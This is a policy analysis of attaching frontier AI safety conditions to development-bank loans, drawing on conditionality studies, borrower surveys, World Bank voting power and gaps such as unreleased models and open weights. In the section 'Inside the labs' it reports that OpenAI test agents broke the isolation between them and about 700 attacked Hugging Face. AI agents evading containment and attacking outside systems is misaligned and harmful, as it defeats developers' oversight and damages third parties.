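Hernandez (2015) calculates in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* that the average number of conditions per World Bank loan in Africa rose from 6.5 in 1980 to 36.5 in 1988. A 1995 loan to Algeria had 77. The average stayed at 20 or more in almost every year until 2007, then fell to 7.6 by 2013.

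The content of the conditions changed too. *The Evolution of World Bank Conditionality* (2020) analysed more than 20,000 conditions dating back to 1989 and found that the Bank had almost entirely dropped key parts of its old free-market programme. The study also found that the content of conditions depended much more on the Bank's policy at the time than on the borrowing country. If the Bank adopted an AI condition, it would therefore probably use much the same text in loans to very different countries.

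Officials in several borrower countries have already complained to Prizzon and colleagues that the banks' technical assistance ignores local laws and politics. One said there was "a lot of 'copy and paste'", and another said that much of the assistance "gathers dust in the drawers". A country that buys a few chatbots could fairly complain if it had to meet the same terms as one that hosts 10,000 advanced chips.

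### What officials object to

Borrowers' dislike of conditions is real but limited. Prizzon and colleagues let officials name as many disadvantages of development-bank money as they liked:

| Disadvantage | All countries | Poorer borrowers | Richer borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval takes too long | 47% | 59% | 32% |
| Too much management and reporting | 39% | 40% | 39% |
| Too many strings and policy conditions | 36% | 39% | 32% |
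| Environmental and social safeguards too onerous | 34% | 40% | 27% |

*Poorer borrowers can get the World Bank's cheapest loans and grants, and richer ones cannot.*

Bank staff overestimate how much governments dislike safeguards. Forty-six percent of bank officials thought governments saw onerous safeguards as a disadvantage, but only 29 percent of government officials said so. Conditions also seldom drive borrowers away. Only 15 percent of all respondents expected their country's demand for these loans and grants to fall over the next five to ten years. That group mainly cited debt, cost and faster money elsewhere, and at most about a fifth of that group mentioned conditions.

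An experiment reported in *Dueling Aid Regimes* (Blair, Custer and Roessler 2022) found even less hostility. In 2020 the researchers showed 3,641 officials, activists, journalists and other influential people in 141 low- and middle-income countries pairs of imaginary aid projects. They randomly varied seven features, including the project's size and whether it came with conditions, and did not name the donor. Respondents did not avoid conditions, and they strongly preferred projects with public terms and with rules on labour, corruption and the environment. They would choose a typical Western project about 70 percent of the time and a typical Chinese one less than half the time. Government officials were no keener than other respondents to avoid rules.

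Respondents gave up nothing by preferring a well-regulated project in a survey, and some may have given the answer they thought an American university wanted. Blair and colleagues note that 98 governments took more than $1 billion each from China between 2000 and 2017. Still, the experiment is good evidence that officials in poor countries don't automatically prefer money without conditions. The result probably applies better to tests of a government chatbot than to the security of model weights, because chatbot tests, like labour and anti-corruption rules, protect a country's own people, while weight security mostly protects foreigners.

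Borrower officials complained to Prizzon and colleagues most often about delay, which suggests that delay should be a lender's main worry. A safety check that holds up approval for three months would make this problem worse. A lender could avoid this by letting the rest of the project start while testers examine the AI system.

### Does Chinese money weaken the World Bank's conditions?

Some governments have turned down loans because of their conditions. After Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the IMF and the World Bank offered to help with rebuilding if the government opened its markets and was more transparent about its finances. China offered a $2 billion low-interest loan secured by oil, and Angola took it. In 2011, Egypt rejected a $3 billion package from the IMF and the World Bank when Qatar and Saudi Arabia offered $1 billion for its budget without conditions.

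These cases don't show whether competition usually changes what the Bank asks for. Hernandez (2017), the published version of the study, examined 54 African countries between 1980 and 2013, though its data on Chinese aid began only in 2000. After controlling for debt, income, the number of sectors each loan covered and other factors, it found that countries with more Chinese aid got World Bank loans with fewer conditions the following year. Aid from rich Western donors generally had no such effect.

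The size of the effect is unclear. The published summary reports 15 percent fewer conditions for every "percentage-point increase" in Chinese aid, which would be enormous. The results in the 2015 version support a much smaller drop of 16 percent when Chinese aid becomes about 2.7 times as large, or about three conditions on a loan with 20. Even this may be too high. The main table gives the effect as −0.15, and other entries in that table seem to make sense only as numbers of conditions. If this one is also a number of conditions, the same rise in Chinese aid would remove less than a fifth of one condition.

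The finding is also fragile. It disappeared in one version of the analysis with fewer control variables, though it returned when Hernandez included aid from other new donors. *Pleasing the Principal* (Clark and Dolan 2020) studied World Bank budget-support loans worldwide from 2005 to 2018 and found no significant effect of Chinese aid. This is a reason not to apply the African result everywhere, though it doesn't refute it. *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality* (Maroof 2020) raises the same doubt about the African sample and separates prior actions from benchmarks, which a government could miss without losing the money. Counting conditions also misses their difficulty, since one hard reform can burden a government more than ten easy ones.

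Chinese finance has clearly helped some governments refuse conditions, but its average effect on World Bank loans is uncertain and probably modest. Western lenders can also have the stronger bargaining position. In 2008 the Democratic Republic of the Congo negotiated a $9.2 billion deal with China, then reduced it and stopped offering its mines as security, because it would have lost large-scale debt relief under the original terms.

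A government's alternative to a World Bank loan for AI depends on what it wants to buy. A ministry that wants a chatbot can build one on a free Chinese model, and no lender can stop it. A government that wants a large data center full of American chips will face US security terms whoever lends the money, so it gains less by refusing a bank's security terms.

### Officials who would welcome the rule

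Some officials may want an AI condition to strengthen their position at home, just as others have asked for IMF conditions. The most likely supporters are cybersecurity agencies and data protection authorities, which are often short of money and staff. A condition that required a small testing team would help them get both.

But these agencies seldom negotiate the loan. In the survey by Prizzon and colleagues, 38 percent of officials in finance and planning ministries preferred budget support to other kinds of loan, compared with 19 percent in other ministries. Budget support gives the finance ministry money it can spend freely, and the agency that wants the rule may not hear about the negotiations until later.

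Good advice may help such an agency more than a loan condition. Brookings' *What makes the World Bank so influential?* describes a study in which researchers found strong evidence that the Bank's analysis and advice influenced policy in recipient countries, but no strong evidence that its lending did. A cybersecurity agency could use a good Bank study of AI-enabled fraud to persuade the cabinet, even if no loan depended on it.

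A serious attack can make a borrower state want stricter rules. In 2022 a ransomware gang crippled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency. The following year the government chose to put an international security standard into its purchasing rules, barring companies from its 5G mobile networks if their home country had not joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. This shut out China's Huawei. The attack was not the only reason, since the United States had lobbied against Huawei and had given Costa Rica $25 million for cyber defence.

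Hackers have since used AI against other borrowers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese hacker had spent nine months using its Claude model against targets in Vietnam, including telephone companies and government databases. In February 2026 the security company Gambit said a hacker had used Claude to steal data from Mexican government agencies, some of which denied a breach. These attacks give officials a reason to want incident reports from developers, but there is little public evidence that any government has asked a lender to require them.

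### Who votes at the World Bank

The World Bank has 189 member countries. In its main lending arm, each member gets a small number of basic votes plus one for every share it owns. The United States has just under 16 percent of the votes, Japan about 7 percent and China about 6 percent. The board has 25 directors. The largest shareholders each have their own director, while Kenya shares one with about twenty other African countries.

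A loan or a new purchasing rule needs only a simple majority, so to defeat one the United States would have to find allies with another 34 percent of the vote. It can by itself block changes to the Bank's founding agreement, because those need 85 percent. In practice the directors usually decide by consensus, and the United States has influence beyond its votes because it has traditionally chosen the Bank's president and Congress decides how much the country gives to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries.

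To test whether this influence affects loan conditions, Clark and Dolan compared the number of conditions ("prior actions") in each budget-support loan with how closely the borrower voted with the United States at the UN. Countries whose votes were furthest from the American position got about 30 percent more conditions than those whose votes were closest, and their conditions covered about 60 percent more policy areas. When they used only complete records, which removed more than 40 percent of the data, the link with the number of conditions disappeared but the link with policy areas remained.

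Clark and Dolan found no sign that borrowers were trading votes for easier loans. Countries with a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, whose votes are especially valuable, did not get fewer conditions. The officials they interviewed could not remember anyone asking to weaken a loan's terms. They conclude that World Bank staff design loans to suit the United States without being told to. Some may be thinking of the Bank's funding or their own careers, and others may share American views. About a quarter of the staff were US citizens.

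If this is right, the United States wouldn't have to vote against an AI safety condition. Staff who know that the United States rejects global governance of AI would probably leave the condition out of the draft, so there would be no record of a dispute.

Shareholders can also weaken a condition after the Bank has adopted it. In *The political economy of conditionality*, Kilby found that the Bank was less likely to withhold money from US allies when their economic policies fell short. In *Corporate Influence in World Bank Lending*, Malik and Stone (2018) found that the Bank was more likely to pay out money that a project's performance did not justify when large American or Japanese multinationals worked on the project or had invested in the country. The pattern did not hold for multinationals from other countries. Many suppliers of AI systems and cloud computing are large American companies,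 so they could press for payment even when they had not provided the required safety documents.

### When the largest shareholder objects

Climate policy shows how the banks might react to US opposition. In 2025 the Trump administration accused the IMF and the World Bank of straying from their core work. The Lowy Institute's *China banks big wins Trump withdraws global aid game* reports that at the Asian Development Bank's meeting in Milan that May, speakers hardly mentioned the word "climate" and no session title included it. Other Western donors continued to stress the subject. This is better evidence of caution than of a change in lending, because a bank can avoid a word and still finance the same projects.

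AI safety clauses could similarly survive under other names. The US government objects to global rules and "speculative risks", but it wants tight security around advanced chips and checks on who rents them. It might well support a loan covenant on data centre security if the bank presented the covenant as protection against theft. It would be much less likely to accept a clause that makes American developers hand over their test results to foreign ministries.

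The Center for Global Development's *Development Finance Cooperation Amidst Great Power Competition* calls worsening relations between the United States and China a direct threat to the World Bank's stable governance. A clause that names California's law as the standard might annoy both governments, since the Trump administration dislikes such laws and China wants AI rules made at the UN.

Other banks have different owners. EU countries and institutions hold a majority of the EBRD, which helps explain why it refers its clients to the EU AI Act. The United States has about 30 percent of the votes at the Inter-American Development Bank, but its borrowing members together have half. African countries hold most of the votes at the African Development Bank. If any development bank adopts frontier-safety clauses soon, it will most likely be the EBRD. But its clients are mostly companies, so the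 clauses would do little to change how ministries buy AI.

### Refusal, bargaining, delay and paper compliance

A borrower that objects to a clause will choose its response according to what it can afford.

| Response | What it would look like | Where it is likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | The government turns down the loan or pays for the AI system itself | Large middle-income states and oil exporters |
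| Bargaining down | "Independent tests" becomes "a plan for independent tests" | Middle-income states that the lender or its main shareholders want to please |
| Delay | The bill waits in parliament and the testers' jobs stay vacant | States with divided governments or few specialists |
| Paper compliance | Officials file the supplier's test results without reading them | Poor states that depend on the loan |

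India and Brazil can borrow on the markets, so they could easily refuse a loan's AI safety conditions. But they would rarely need to reject a whole loan. If an AI assistant makes up only $30 million of a $150 million project, a finance ministry could pay for it from its own budget and borrow the rest from the bank. This kind of refusal attracts no attention, and the bank would lose its influence over the part of the project that worried it.

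Vietnam, for example, can bargain over conditions because it has several lenders to choose from. In an earlier health loan, it got a planned licensing system reduced to a database. Countries friendly with the United States may find bargaining easier still, since their loans tend to start with fewer conditions.

Complying only on paper is the most likely response in the poorest states, and probably the most common overall. Malawi can't easily give up cheap loans, and a visiting bank official can see that a ministry has a safety report but not whether anyone there understood it. The ministry may comply this way without objecting to the rule.

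Delay is just as hard to interpret, because a government that lacks experts behaves much like one that is stalling. A lender can tell the two apart by offering to pay the testers' salaries. If qualified people apply but the jobs are still vacant a year later, the government probably never wanted the rule.

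## What would this route miss?

Even if every borrower state accepted the safety conditions, hired the testers and enforced every clause, much of the severe risk from frontier AI would remain, because it comes from companies, data centres and people that have no dealings with borrower governments.

| What the conditions would miss | Who could act instead |
|---|---|
| Training and internal testing at frontier labs | The labs' home governments |
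| Data centres in rich states | Host governments and countries that export chips |
| Data centres built with private or export-credit money | The companies and agencies that provide the money |
| Open-weight models | The developers, before they release the weights |
| Chatbots that people use on their own | The developers and their home regulators |
| Attackers in other countries | Police, and whoever defends the targets |

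### Inside the labs

A purchase condition takes effect only when a developer has something to sell. By then the developer has trained the model, tested it and perhaps used it in its own work for months.

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform from which people all over the world download AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. No ministry could have set terms for a model that was not on sale. At best, OpenAI's customers could have learned of the attack afterwards through a clause requiring incident reports.

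The attack happened even though OpenAI was already subject to California's law, which requires large developers to manage severe risks from their internal use of models. A government that buys from OpenAI has less authority over the company than California does, but it could ask a lab how it controls its unreleased models and buy elsewhere if the answer is poor.

### Data centres that development lenders don't pay for

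The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is planning data centres near Abu Dhabi that would use 5 gigawatts of power, nearly 17 times as much as the Johor campus that the World Bank Group helped finance. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the project builds on a technology agreement between the UAE and US governments. The UAE does not need development loans. Gulf monarchies do pay the World Bank for advice, but as paying clients they choose the topics.

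The main outside rules for these sites are the US terms on chip exports, which can loosen for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In July 2026, Washington gave the UAE easier access to advanced chips (Varghese, *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*).

The UAE has its own reasons to protect the data centres. It is revising the plan because of the war with Iran, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace the single campus. This should help against missiles, but it may make models easier to steal if a company keeps a copy at every site, because it would have more copies to guard. A safety rule that covers only very large data centres might also miss some of the smaller sites.

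Private money limits the lenders' influence in poorer countries too. IFC's early support for the Johor campus attracted commercial finance, as intended, but a developer with several offers can turn down the one with the strictest terms. The largest American cloud companies barely need a development bank. Their planned investment is larger than the economies of many countries, according to the World Bank.

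The World Bank Group does have some influence over private investors through its insurance arm, MIGA, which covers political risks such as expropriation. The World Bank lists MIGA's guarantees among its tools for supporting data centres, and MIGA could make security a condition of cover.

Export-credit agencies, which lend or insure to help their own countries' companies sell abroad, have separate terms. Under an OECD recommendation, agencies in rich countries compare large projects with the environmental and social standards of the World Bank or IFC. If IFC adopted a standard on data centre security, these agencies might eventually apply it too. China is not an OECD member, so its export-credit bank could still finance the same data centre without requiring it to meet the standard.

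### Models that nobody has to buy

The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download its model, change it and use it commercially. If a ministry hires a company to build a service on the model, it can put safety terms in the contract. But there is no such contract if the ministry's own programmers download the model, or if a bank, a university or a criminal gang does.

DeepSeek is especially popular where American services are expensive or unavailable. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that use of DeepSeek in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions, and that its market share was 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. World Bank loan conditions would not apply in any of these three countries, because the Bank halted its programmes in Russia and Belarus in 2022 and Cuba is not a member.

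Microsoft sells competing AI services, and it bases these estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for people who use other devices. The figures probably reflect use of DeepSeek's free chatbot more than copies of the model that organisations run themselves, outside the developer's control. They show where Chinese AI is popular, but not how many organisations run their own copies.

Open models account for 20 percent of AI use worldwide, measured by the amount of text processed, but only 4 percent of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites these figures from the software foundation Mozilla. By some measures, the best open models are only about 3 percent behind closed ones on some tasks, including coding. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition.

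A developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and users can train away its safeguards, so for severe risks the most useful safety tests come before release. At that stage, only the developer can run them and only its home government can easily demand them. A borrower state can still test the versions its own organisations adapt, but a person with bad intentions won't submit one for testing.

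### Chatbots that people use on their own

In the first quarter of 2026, 15.4 percent of people in the Global South used generative AI, compared with 27.5 percent in the Global North, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). That is roughly 650 million to 1 billion people in the Global South, depending on whether the percentage covers working-age adults or the whole population, and few of them are likely to be using a tool their government bought.

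Even officials often use tools that their employer has not approved. In late 2023, UNESCO surveyed 560 judges, prosecutors and other judicial workers in 96 countries. Of these, 44 percent had used AI tools such as ChatGPT at work, but only 9 percent said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training (UNESCO, 2024). With about six respondents per country, the survey cannot represent the world's courts, and the figures are now three years old. Still, people in many courts were clearly using AI before the courts had rules for it. UNDP, the UN's development agency, reports that 73 percent of respondents wanted mandatory regulation.

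When the World Bank surveyed governments in early 2026, none of the low-income ones had organisation-wide licences for generative AI. Buying an approved tool would help only partly. The Bank cites a study of more than 32,000 employees in 47 countries, in which nearly 70 percent preferred free public tools to the ones their employer provided, and almost half had uploaded sensitive work information to a public tool.

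Frontier-safety requirements address severe risks, such as the possibility that a chatbot might help a user make a biological weapon. A judge who pastes a case file into the same chatbot may expose someone's private life, but that is not a severe risk in this sense. Whether the chatbot would help make a weapon depends on the developer's safeguards, and people in borrower states already benefit from those if the company offers the same model everywhere. Purchase conditions would add little protection against this risk unless they made the developer improve the model for all its users.

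### Attackers in other countries

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations around the world. If one of the targets had been in Kenya, perfect enforcement of Kenyan AI law would not have stopped the hackers, because they were in another country and used an American company's model.

Checks on data centre customers would also miss most attackers. One or two eight-chip servers can run many of the strongest open-weight models, so an attacker could stay far below a reporting limit such as 1,000 chips.

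Some governments support the attackers. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. North Korea is not a member of the World Bank and is already under heavy sanctions, so it has no development loan to lose. A borrower state can do more by protecting its own networks, and a lender can fund that work without imposing any rule on AI developers.

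### Tests that go out of date

Even where the conditions apply, a ten-year loan that fixes the rules at signing may leave borrowers enforcing outdated ones for much of its term. Suppose a loan signed in 2026 requires a data centre to report any customer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold a year. If that continued, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take only about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2028. Another company could then train an equally capable model without triggering a report.

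Developers keep training larger models, so more of them pass any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Many of those will be far from the frontier by then, and a small regulator could spend all its time on them.

The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use training compute thresholds must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would reduce their workload but exempt more of the capable models that developers had trained with relatively little compute. This is a good reason to follow *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures.

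Safety tests age quickly too. Ho and colleagues note that most AI benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, and a test that every model passes no longer separates more capable models from less capable ones. A test's procedure can also become outdated. Britain's AI Security Institute found that limiting an agent's computing power during a test can make the agent look less capable than it is (*More compute, more capability*). If a contract copied a limit from 2026, its tests might therefore understate the abilities of a model from 2030, even if the questions were new.

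AI progress has also sped up. The best score on an index that combines many tests grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the largest site would have about 35 times the computing capacity after three years, so a contract's definition of a "large" data centre could be obsolete before construction finished.

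A list of tests that the lender kept up to date would avoid some of this. But the government would be agreeing to duties that nobody has written yet, and its parliament could reasonably object. Borrowers would have more reason to accept such a list if they helped revise it and had the right to challenge expensive changes.

A national law is harder to update than a list. The European Commission can change the EU's computing threshold without passing a new law, but a country that copied the number into its own statute might need its parliament to amend it.

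### Less time for local harms

Most regulators have plenty of other work, and enforcing frontier-safety conditions leaves less time for it. UNDP reports that 67 percent of countries score below 25 out of 100 on responsible AI governance, which includes data protection, accountability and transparency. It also warns that AI services may leave out people who are poorly represented in digital data, such as women and rural communities. About 150 million adults in Southeast Asia remain digitally excluded.

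Many local problems can be solved without expertise in frontier AI. In February 2024 a Chilean environmental court revoked part of Google's permit for a $200 million data centre, after residents of a drought-stricken area objected to how much water it would use. The court needed to understand water use and the local climate. Google later agreed to cool the site with air.

The World Bank sees a similar trade-off in regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out AI products under a regulator's supervision. It warns that a poorly planned sandbox can take staff away from the regulator's core duties. Judging by those in financial technology, each sandbox costs from about $25,000 to more than $1 million to run.

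Suppose a data protection office has ten investigators, each of whom resolves 60 complaints a year. If a loan's safety conditions occupy three of them, the office resolves 180 fewer complaints. In Malaysia, which hosts large data centres, this might be worthwhile if the three investigators prevented the theft of a powerful model. In Malawi, they would mostly read reports on tests that a foreign company had already finished, and would probably do more good by handling complaints.

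Paying for extra staff works only if qualified people are available. Otherwise, a new testing team may recruit from the country's cyberattack response team. Lenders could reduce this problem by having a shared team test the models and by first funding skills that apply to both AI-assisted and ordinary harms, since people who can trace an AI-assisted attack on a power company can also trace ordinary bank fraud.

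### How many buyers it would take

Some of these gaps would narrow if enough buyers asked for the same thing. For example, if ministries got a developer to store its model's weights more securely, they would also protect people who never bought the model. The developer would have to secure every copy of the weights, because a thief could otherwise take an unprotected one.

The market share needed for this depends on what the buyers want. Suppose a developer has $40 billion in yearly sales and makes 25 cents of profit on each dollar, or $10 billion. If it refuses the buyers' request, it loses their business, so it should agree when the lost profit would exceed the cost of complying.

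| What the buyers ask for | Yearly cost to the developer | Share of sales that must depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of existing safety documents | $1 million | 0.01% |
| Independent tests of each new model | $20 million | 0.2% |
| Much stronger security for model weights | $1 billion | 10% |
| Three more months of testing before each release | $3 billion | 30% |

*Invented figures. The share is the yearly cost divided by $10 billion.*

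Development banks put roughly $200 billion a year into their operations, which is less than 0.2 percent of the world economy. If AI spending were distributed like other spending, they might control, as a rough estimate, the same share of the AI market. That would easily be enough to obtain the documents, but not quite enough for the independent tests.

Together, the governments of all low- and middle-income countries except China would have a stronger position. These countries produce about a fifth of the world's output, and the World Bank says public purchasing is worth 15 to 22 percent of GDP in many developing countries. Their governments would therefore account for about 3 or 4 percent of the market, enough to obtain the tests but not better security.

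Public purchasing averages 12.7 percent of GDP in OECD countries. Adding their governments would bring the total to about 11 percent, just above the level needed for the security improvements. Without the United States, whose government opposes global AI rules, the total would fall to around 8 percent, and buyers would need support from private companies to win those improvements. To win three more months of testing, they would need that support even with the United States. These estimates probably overstate the contribution of poorer countries, which are likely to spend a smaller share of their income on AI than rich countries do.

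The buyers would also have to be willing to go without the product. The World Bank points to GAVI, an alliance that pools demand for vaccines from many poorer countries, as a model for buying AI tools together. GAVI has donors' money to spend, so manufacturers have a clear reason to meet its terms. A group of ministries that signed a joint letter but kept buying from the cheapest developer would have much less influence.

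Joint purchasing would have the least effect on open-weight models. They account for 20 percent of use but only 4 percent of revenue, so most of their users have no payment to withhold. A developer that gives its model away to gain influence or attract other business might not change it even if every government in the group stopped paying.
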